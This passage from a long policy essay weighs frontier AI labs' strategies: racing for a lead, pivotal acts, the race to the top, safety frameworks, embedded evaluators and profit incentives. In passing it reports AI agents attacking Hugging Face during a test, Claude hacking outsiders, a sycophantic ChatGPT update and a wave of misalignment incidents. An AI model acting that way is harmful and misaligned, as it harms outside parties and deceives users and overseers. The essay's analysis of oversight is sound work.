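3. They use their joint lead to study alignment with the help of their most advanced models.
4. They release a superintelligence, which they hope is aligned, at the last moment before a less careful company would release its own.

Suppose the careless companies would reach superintelligence in December. If a careful company is close to it by October, it can spend two months on research with nearly superintelligent models and still finish first. Superintelligence arrives no earlier than it would have, but the last two months are much more useful for research. If the careful company's progress helps its rivals reach superintelligence in October too, the lead disappears and everyone has two months less to prepare. The plan therefore works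 only if the company can get ahead without speeding up its rivals.

The length of the lead matters too. As an invented example, suppose the risk is 20% and a full year of research at the brink would halve it. With steady progress, shorter leads would have these effects:

| Time spent on safety | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 19.5% |
| One month | 18.9% |
| Six weeks | 18.5% |
| Six months | 14.1% |
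| One year | 10% |

CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use its lead to work on alignment, and then go on to superintelligence and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single drastic action that would stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month.

CA23 considers this plan deeply flawed but gives six arguments in its favour. Making humanity permanently safe is very hard, and few people have proposed a complete plan for it. Anthropic's models behave better than OpenAI's. Commercial success brings influence over policy, and Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The plan might be the best one available if the risk of misalignment is negligible. Finally, people today are not very moral, which might be a reason for Anthropic to gain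 power.

The last two arguments are the weakest. If the risk of misalignment were negligible, there would be little need for an especially careful company, or for a lead that gives it time to work on alignment. Human immorality is a reason to give Anthropic power only if its leaders are more moral than other people and would stay that way after gaining power. The argument about complete plans is stronger, because critics who say only that a company should stop still have to explain what happens if its rivals continue.

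In his November essay, Amodei rejects part of CA23's description. He denies that Anthropic's strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", and says the aim is to get the industry to adopt better practices. But he admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

Amodei also says that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He calls the delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If CA23's estimate of the lead is right, Anthropic was willing to risk losing all of it, which is some evidence that it would give up a lead for safety when needed.

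Anthropic has also made a much smaller promise. Whenever it finishes a model more capable than any before it, it will wait two weeks before putting that model to work on capabilities research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this extremely inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and a decisive level of capability, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks. Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and a first small step, so it could get longer, but in the table above, 14 days hardly changes the risk.

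Even a good lead might be too short to make the risk very small. The forecaster Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, that this would take many years. If so, Plan C could be better than racing to the end and still leave an intolerable danger. Alexander can accept this because he proposes the plan only if the world has failed to get a pause. Even Mowshowitz, who condemns building such AI at all, thinks his practical differences with Alexander are smaller than they look, because both support a global pause.

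### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead a team that built research infrastructure. He left in 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, argues that a company's belief in its own goodness can gradually lead it to race:

1. Anthropic's staff believe it is more likely than its competitors to do good.
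2. It therefore seems altruistic to keep Anthropic ahead.
3. Staying ahead becomes a reason to compromise on safety.
4. The compromises are easier to defend if the competitors are untrustworthy, so people at Anthropic have an incentive to think badly of them.

Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic changed. At first it was unsure whether to do research on more capable AI. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and later it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. He was disturbed that Anthropic needed such a strong reason to risk falling behind. He adds that altruistic people find it especially painful to consider that their work may be harmful. He says he didn't see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left.

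Thompson (2026), a business analyst outside Anthropic, similarly argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

A developer with an incentive to distrust its rivals may still be right to distrust them. Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI's leaders before they had a company of their own to defend, and OpenAI's board later dismissed Altman for a lack of candour. Any developer that calls itself the responsible one, not just Anthropic, has a reason to think the others irresponsible.

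Zarkesh's evidence comes from one company, which he credits with letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next training run and moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Distrust hasn't prevented all cooperation. In the Chinese news report *Altman提出AI发展的三条"终局之路"*, 龙 says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are setting up a joint standards body to support embedded evaluators, although they disagree about whether it should run its own tests.

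A good test of the argument is whether Anthropic would accept a limit that ended its lead. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which companies normally guard closely. These figures measure how badly a model predicts text, so they roughly track progress in training. Zarkesh regards the disclosure as "a true olive branch" and a possible basis for a shared speed limit, though he accepts that OpenAI may prefer this measure because it suits OpenAI. *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he criticized Amodei for giving the disclosure a single sentence and urged Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more. If Anthropic accepted limits that weakened OpenAI but rejected every limit that weakened itself, that would support Zarkesh's suspicion.

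### A single dominant superintelligence

Plan C could leave one company with more power than any government. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reports that Altman described three possible "endgames" for AI to OpenAI's staff in October 2026. In one, an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects all the frontier laboratories. In another, the laboratories merge their work in an international consortium like CERN, the physics laboratory. In the third, one developer achieves self-improving AI, becomes overwhelmingly rich and uses its power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI.

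Altman prefers the inspectors and called the single-company ending "terrible". He named it the "Eliezer plan" after Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once gave destroying the world's GPUs as an example of a pivotal act. The name is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky now argues that nobody should build superintelligence. According to 龙, some employees took it as a veiled criticism of Anthropic.

The case against a single winner applies even if its leaders mean well, because nobody else would be strong enough to correct any mistake they made about what is good for people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, argues that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power" and that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Buterin makes a related complaint about the people who favour Plan C. He thinks the Bay Area's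 AI thinkers have moved from seeking large coalitions to trusting small ones.

Defenders of the plan can reasonably reply that refusing to seek a lead doesn't guarantee a balance of power, because a less careful company may win instead. Several companies racing with equally dangerous systems could also be worse than one company with time to be careful. Alexander's version allows two or more companies to share the lead. This weakens the objection about a single winner, although a small group could still dominate everyone else.

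Altman has an interest here too, since a company that isn't clearly ahead benefits when people fear domination by the leader. He prefers international inspection, but he also told his staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, and the company is still in the race that could lead to the outcome he calls terrible.

### The case for democracies

Amodei's argument about which countries should lead is more about power than carelessness. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he feared that an authoritarian government could make its rule permanent by using AI for autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and personalized propaganda.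 Dubach's *Two Anthropics* quotes that essay's conclusion that people cannot accept autocracy once powerful AI exists.

This is a serious danger, and Amodei includes democratic governments and AI companies among those that might abuse powerful AI. But an AI that escapes human control would be as deadly if Americans had built it, so anyone making this argument has to weigh the danger of tyranny against the danger of building AI too quickly.

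For example, suppose hypothetically that racing raises democracies' chance of being first from 70% to 90%, but also raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 20%. The table gives the expected value of each policy, counting a good outcome under democratic leadership as 1 and extinction as 0.

| Value of a world under authoritarian AI | Slower development | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 0.63 | 0.72 |
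| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Racing is clearly better only if an authoritarian victory is almost as bad as extinction. Some people would say a permanent tyranny is that bad. Others would point out that people living under past tyrannies usually preferred being alive, and that those tyrannies ended, although one with obedient machines might not.

The argument also assumes that an authoritarian state is trying to build superintelligence. DeepSeek says it is pursuing artificial general intelligence, but the Chinese government's main AI programme of 2025, "AI Plus", focused on spreading AI through industry and public services. The government's priorities could change quickly if its leaders decided that superintelligence was close.

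Fear of China gives American companies no reason to race one another. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If they slowed down together, they could give up much of that lead without falling behind. Anthropic's six-week delay used between a ninth and a quarter of it.

### Computing power and export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Anthropic wants the restrictions enforced more strictly. gu-log (2026) summarizes the company's paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. In one scenario, the United States and its allies keep their lead in chips and models, and democracies have time to set the rules. In the other, Chinese laboratories catch up by obtaining chips, renting data centres abroad and distilling American models, which means training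 their own models on the American models' answers.

In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15%. Its sample covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so the five-to-one ratio is rough. Developers had been increasing the computing power they used to train the largest models four- or fivefold each year. At that rate, a fivefold advantage amounts to a lead of about a year, close to the gap that Amodei describes.

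Export controls can support a slowdown as well as a race. If China has fewer chips, American developers can spend more time on safety without losing their lead, which is why Amodei combines the controls with pacing. But the lead depends on politics, and in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which was much more powerful than the chips Nvidia could sell there before.

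Racing can also shorten the lead. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up Chinese AI because Chinese developers distil its models, training their own on the outputs. Chip controls don't prevent this, and every stronger model an American company sells gives its competitors better outputs to train on. A country that wanted to keep its lead would therefore protect its models and limit access to the best ones, which conflicts with its companies' need for customers.

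### Whether rivalry blocks an agreement

Zarkesh's other charge is that Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish" views have made national and international cooperation harder. China has responded badly to some of these views. In September 2026, Amodei called for pacing and asked the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while maintaining export controls. Beijing denounced the proposal as fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook", according to the AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. A government could understandably hear the proposal as a request to accept a permanent disadvantage.

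Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai responded more calmly to Anthropic's proposals for a conditional pause, noting that both the United States and China would have to take part. But they also saw the company's safety message as part of a longer-term strategy that included defence work and political advocacy. A company that sells AI to one country's military will have trouble persuading the other country that it wants only safety.

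Chinese distrust of Anthropic exists alongside concern about the dangers of AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. A government-backed safety framework published the following year included a warning that AI might one day try to seize control from humans. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

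The United States and China have stayed in contact despite their rivalry. In his November essay, Amodei praises the White House for steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced these steps around a Chinese state visit in September. A hotline could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

A limit would be much harder to agree on because each side would need to know that the other was obeying it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's explanation that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. The inspections and trust needed for earlier arms treaties also took decades to develop. These objections are strong against an agreement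 that relies on promises, but weaker against one that tracks chips and large data centres, which are harder to hide than software.

Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The pause would use up some of the American lead, and China could exploit it. But the United States would try to find out whether China is willing to slow down, rather than race on the assumption that it isn't.

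## Raising safety standards by competing

A careful developer could make AI safer without winning the race if its competitors copied its precautions. Amodei calls this strategy the race to the top, in which a company adopts safety practices while competing, so that rivals come under pressure to match them. It would be the main source of *m* in the earlier inequality, the risk that a company removes by influencing its rivals. The strategy depends on a chain of events:

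1. A company adopts a practice that makes its AI safer.
2. Researchers, customers or the public notice, and the company gains recruits, sales or esteem.
3. Rivals see what they are losing and adopt the practice too.
4. They apply it as strictly as the first company did, and keep to it when it becomes expensive.

### Amodei's account

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes several ways for a company to raise standards elsewhere. Other developers can use the safety techniques it publishes, good practices attract talented people, and published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. His main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks candidates who accept to tell the companies they turned down that they "chose Anthropic because of X". Once a few do this, he says,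 other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since nobody has to organize it.

This is believable because frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about AI. But a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it, and Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies. New employees may also exaggerate how much X mattered to them when their future chief executive has just asked them to mention it.

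Recruitment is likely to spread cheap precautions much more easily than expensive ones. Suppose a company loses five researchers, each worth $10 million to it, because it lacks some practice. It should adopt the practice if that costs less than $50 million, as publishing a document or hiring a small testing team would. But if the practice were delaying a model, and the delay cost a company the size of Anthropic 5% of a quarter's revenue, it would lose about $840 million. The company would have to be losing 84 such researchers before copying the practice made commercial sense.

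Customers are a weaker source of pressure. A bank can check whether a model writes good software, but it can't easily check whether the model would conceal its aims. Customers sometimes want the less safe option. Zarkesh says Anthropic decided to stop offering zero data retention, under which it keeps no record of what a business sends to its models, and then reversed the decision. He counts this among the safety policies that were dropped because of competition. Such records help a developer detect misuse, but a business that wants privacy can buy from someone else.

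Amodei sees a "real tension" because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards but, he admits, also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. A developer slightly behind the leader might have most of the good influence while speeding up the race less. To justify leading, Anthropic would have to show that the extra influence is worth the extra speed.

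### The spread of safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy tying safeguards to its models' dangerous capabilities. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon until the developer had blocked such requests and secured the model's weights against theft. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the first from a leading developer. In it, Anthropic originally promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.

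| Date | What happened | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic published its policy | METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped to develop the idea |
| December 2023 | OpenAI published a draft of its Preparedness Framework | Britain had asked developers for their safety policies before a summit in November |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework | Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul four days later |
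| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks, and xAI published a draft | The deadline agreed in Seoul fell that month |
| January 2026 | California began requiring large developers to publish frameworks | This was a legal duty |

OpenAI's framework is the most likely case of imitation. It came three months after Anthropic's and had a similar structure, with levels of danger and safeguards for each. But OpenAI was also answering the British government, which had asked companies about "responsible capability scaling". That phrase resembles the name of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic may have influenced its rivals partly by shaping what governments asked of them.

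The deadline better explains the February 2025 frameworks, since several very different companies published within days of one another. But Zhipu AI in China and Mistral in France, which had also made the promise in Seoul, missed the deadline. Chinese developers had separate safety commitments, drawn up by a government-backed industry association and signed by DeepSeek, Alibaba and others in December 2024.

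If OpenAI would otherwise have waited for the Seoul deadline, Anthropic's example brought OpenAI's framework forward by about 14 months. The effect was larger if developers would not have made the Seoul promise without Anthropic's policy, and smaller if METR would otherwise have persuaded another developer to go first.

Safety frameworks have affected what companies do. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against biological weapons with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same with its ChatGPT agent in July. Two months is a short time to copy such safeguards, and both companies were responding to their own models' capabilities. The frameworks may have spread by imitation, but similar capabilities are enough to explain why both companies acted on them at about the same time.

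### The weakening of commitments

In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy to say that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was reaching the same dangerous capability without equivalent ones. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. This is the same counterfactual argument used to justify founding a new company, applied here to weakening a safeguard. Google DeepMind published a similar condition in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April. Whether they copied Anthropic or all three saw the same problem, each developer's caution came to depend on that of its least careful serious rival.

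The third version of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, went further and dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Zarkesh attributes the change to competitive pressure. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Circumstances do change, and a badly written rule could require a pointless pause. But a promise to pause only constrains a company once its safeguards fall behind, and that is when the company will most want flexibility.

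Anthropic's six-week training delay came after it had dropped the promise, which is some evidence that dropping a promise doesn't necessarily make a company reckless. But voluntary restraint does less to slow rivals down than a binding promise would, because they can't rely on it when they make their own plans.

### How embedded evaluators spread

The history of embedded evaluators is shorter, and the companies have said more about their reasons. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside assessors employee-like access and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. On September 12, Altman pledged that OpenAI would follow. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's, and the similar wording of the two pledges supports this reading.

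There are several other possible causes:

- **A shared incident.** NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that Altman's promise also came after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei gave the same attack as a reason for his own proposal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.
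- **Government pressure.** Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.
- **Earlier practice.** OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* dates its support for independent tests of early model versions to GPT-4, which came out in 2023.
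- **The evaluators themselves.** In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR, which had also helped to develop safety frameworks, may have done as much as any developer to spread both practices.

The attack on Hugging Face best explains why both companies wanted more outside scrutiny that autumn. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies also said they had slowed some of their training after a wave of misalignment incidents. But the attack doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access specifically, or why he did it so soon after Amodei. Anthropic's example probably affected the form and timing of OpenAI's promise more than the decision to seek outside help.

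### What the two companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) describes them in detail in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the four have set out their conditions, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

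| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people with ongoing access | Six people for four months from Apollo; a six-week pilot with Transluce |
| Information | About the same as Anthropic's own risk team, except customer data, legally privileged material and usually model architecture | Selected models, records and tests for an agreed investigation; OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more |
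| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks | If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for preset categories and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not merely because Apollo's findings are unfavourable |
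| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can say how much access it had | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models; Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read Slack, where its employees message each other. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI and Transluce have also agreed to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

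The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI because METR has the best terms that Anthropic offers anyone. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier see only what Anthropic chooses to show them and need its approval to publish. Anthropic's other partners are at early stages and have less access than METR. OpenAI's agreements resemble Anthropic's middle tier, in which evaluators can publish without approval but see less of the company than those in the top tier. One of OpenAI's agreements is fairly generous within its limits, since METR will set its own priorities in looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for success).

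The written terms also don't reliably show what the public will learn. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claims on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, although the review was unflattering. As 春夏冬 reports, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training.

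METR based its next assessment on more than eleven weeks inside the company and about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

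Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable safety reason and also a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Competition limits even the strongest form of outside scrutiny, because evidence that would help the public judge a developer's speed may also help its rivals catch up.

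OpenAI has therefore copied the idea of embedded evaluators but gives them only part of the access. Imitation often has this problem, because outsiders hear that a company has embedded evaluators long before they learn what the evaluators can see. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face warns that inconsistent methods also make evaluators' results hard to compare. A common standard would make it harder for a company to get the same credit while giving evaluators less access.

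### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026, someone leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who works on AI policy, responded by listing nine Anthropic actions that he found hard to reconcile with its warnings. Amodei replied at length. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's response | Bearing on the race to the top |
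|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion of computing, spends heavily on speeding up AI research, and has Claude leading 26% of its AI development tasks (four items) | This is ordinary business from before his call for pacing | Strong, because speed is the main cost of the strategy |
| It dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop | It needed flexibility | Strong, because rivals can copy a weaker commitment |
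| It was the first to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with nothing binding on its internal use of models | It needed flexibility | Strong, for the same reason |
| It told Congress that a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, and later retreated from this | Anthropic could have handled it better | Moderate, because the strategy relies partly on candid accounts of risk |
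| It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | Anthropic could have handled it better | Moderate, because it is a reason to keep racing |
| Its draft bill would override parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled it better | Weak, because it concerns law more than imitation |

Amodei is right that buying computers is ordinary business. But this is a better defense against the charge of hypocrisy than against the charge of speeding up the race, because AI companies speed it up through ordinary business. The comment about second place also goes further than his November footnote, where he wrote that a company can raise standards without leading.

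The compliance framework may be partly a side effect of regulation. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less in the document the law covers. If other developers also start keeping their stronger promises in a separate document, Anthropic will have set a bad precedent.

Amodei answered with a list of safety choices from the past year that had cost Anthropic money or political support, and said that they far outweighed Calvin's list. They included:

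- supporting SB 53, the California law that requires safety frameworks, and arguing for a stronger version of it;
- strict safeguards against biological weapons;
- delaying the Mythos model;
- a dispute with the Department of War;
- supporting export controls and refusing to sell to Chinese companies;
- detailed reports on its models and their risks;
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

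Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them. Their cost is good evidence that Anthropic cares about more than profit, but weaker evidence for the race to the top, which requires other companies to follow. The gift of stock, for instance, may do a lot of good, but it doesn't make any model safer. Other companies are also less likely to copy an expensive sacrifice than a cheap one.

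The choices also had different effects on rivals. Supporting SB 53 raised standards most directly, because the law binds other large developers whether or not they want to follow Anthropic's example, but it did so through regulation rather than competition. Anthropic's continued support for export controls failed to raise standards among rivals, since Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI was ceasing to support them.

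Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War had mixed results. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government moved to stop using Anthropic's products. Claude then became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, so the public rewarded the refusal. OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours. Altman said the agreement included the same two limits, which suggests OpenAI felt some pressure to match Anthropic. But OpenAI also took business that Anthropic had put at risk by insisting on those limits.

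The weakened framework and the biological safeguards are the items on the two lists most relevant to the argument, because other developers could copy either. Counting the items on each side would be misleading. Many good reports might not make up for one change that made every developer less willing to pause, and a single safeguard could outweigh years of faster progress if it prevented a pandemic.

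### Whether competition raises or lowers standards

The main objection to the race to the top is that the same competitive pressure can also lower safety standards. A company that drops a precaution can release its model sooner, gain customers and investment, and put pressure on its rivals to do the same. Amodei agrees that this race to the bottom is "very real" but thinks the race to the top is a powerful way to counteract it. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with important precedents on safety and transparency but also thinks it pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

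The pressure to lower safety standards has some advantages over the pressure to raise them. A company that cuts a month of testing saves that time immediately, even if no outsider finds out, but a company that adds a month gains recruits or esteem only if people notice and believe it. Speed also helps a company in every market, while caution matters mainly to people who already worry about AI. But a serious accident can suddenly make caution much more valuable, as the attack on Hugging Face seems to have done.

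So far, competition has helped to spread documents, tests and outside evaluators, which are fairly cheap, but it hasn't preserved promises to stop, which could be very expensive. Those promises matter most if safeguards fall far behind capabilities.

The internal records that would test the counterfactual argument could also help measure both effects, if they showed how each important safety decision changed a developer's testing and release dates. Evidence for the race to the top would include a company adopting a costly practice before any law or deadline required it, with internal messages showing it was losing recruits or customers to a more careful rival. Evidence for the race to the bottom would include a company shortening its tests or relaxing a safeguard because a competitor was about to release a model.

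Suppose that in one year developers added ten weeks of safety testing to match their rivals and cut 25 weeks to keep up with them. Competition would then have reduced testing by 15 weeks overall, even if every company had good practices that others had copied. Weeks of testing are a crude measure, since a week spent on a serious danger is worth more than a month of routine checks, but they would be a better measure than a list of announcements.

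Embedded evaluators are well placed to collect these figures, and METR has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators could publish the number of weeks gained and lost without revealing how any model works. But they would need to read the messages in which managers discuss their competitors, which OpenAI's assessors currently can't do. It would be most useful to record cases where a framework calls for a delay just as a rival is about to release a comparable model.

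## Whether frontier AI should be built for profit

Frontier developers compete mostly for money, and the pressure to shorten safety tests would be weaker if nobody had customers to win or investors to please. Developers answer that without the money they could do no good at all. Their argument is roughly this:

1. It is better for careful people to train frontier models than to leave the work to others.
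2. Training these models costs more than donors will give.
3. A company can raise enough by selling access to its models and shares in itself.
4. The need to sell doesn't change the company's decisions about safety by enough to cancel the good it does.

### What frontier AI costs

No donor could keep a company like Anthropic going. OpenAI began by relying on donors, who gave it about $130 million, but Anthropic's bills are now hundreds of times larger. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that the company has contracts to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, and that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. By comparison, the Gates Foundation planned to spend $9 billion in 2026, and Americans gave about $590 billion to charities of every kind in 2024.

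So far, customers have paid most of Anthropic's costs. By Mowshowitz's figures, the company reached the frontier while spending only about $10 billion of the capital it had raised. Its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 11% on revenue of $16.8 billion, which implies costs of about $15 billion for the quarter. At that rate, a nonprofit that ran the same laboratory and gave its models away would need about $60 billion a year.

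But a nonprofit wouldn't need as much computing as a commercial laboratory, which uses a good deal of it to serve paying customers. The rest is expensive partly because rivals spend so much, and a laboratory willing to stay a little behind them would need far less. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the price of the chips. So the capital argument, though strong for anyone who has to lead, is much weaker for anyone who wants to study safety on models that are nearly as good.

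### Influence, wide use and competition

Developers also defend the business form on the grounds that commercial success makes governments and rivals more willing to listen to a company. But revenue buys influence for careless companies too. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation. A rival group that opposes strict state rules had already raised about $125 million, with backing from Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

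Another defence is that wide use exposes faults. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter people and agree with almost anything they said. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Developers do learn from this, but it requires users, not profit, and a nonprofit could have released the same model. Wide use also exposes common faults much more reliably than rare and disastrous ones. Serious faults can appear before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

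The most ambitious defence is that competition itself does good. In its November statement, OpenAI argues that competition drives progress, gives people choice and keeps power from concentrating.

Competition gives customers a choice and drives progress, though critics also object to faster progress. The claim that competition spreads power is weaker, because the competitors share many owners and suppliers. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%. Both sell it computing, and Google also competes with it. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, bought Anthropic shares in November. These holdings carry no general votes, but Anthropic's suppliers also have contracts that determine when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner has no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic. Even so, the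 few developers depend on one another's shareholders, so power is less widely spread than their number suggests.

### How profit could distort decisions

According to Nolan, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, or 26 times a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. If investors one day valued it at five times revenue, as they do many mature software companies, its revenue would have to grow about fivefold just to support that price. Investors have paid for that growth and will be disappointed if the company doesn't grow.

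Shareholders' financial interest in safety is also far smaller than humanity's. Suppose a delay would lower the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. That would be worth about $1.8 billion, or ten days of Anthropic's revenue, to the shareholders of a company valued at $1.76 trillion, but it would save 8.2 million lives on average. Shareholders also want to live, but directors who considered only the share price would reject any delay that cost more than $1.8 billion.

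Employees and founders also hold shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has about 240 million shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the sale price of $83 a share. These holdings can matter even if nobody is greedy. In a 1995 experiment by the economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of people read the same evidence about a road accident and then negotiated a settlement. When they knew which side they were on before reading, 28% of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they found out afterwards. People who already have a stake seem to read the evidence differently, and most people who judge a model's safety from inside a company already own part of that company.

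### Where money changed a decision

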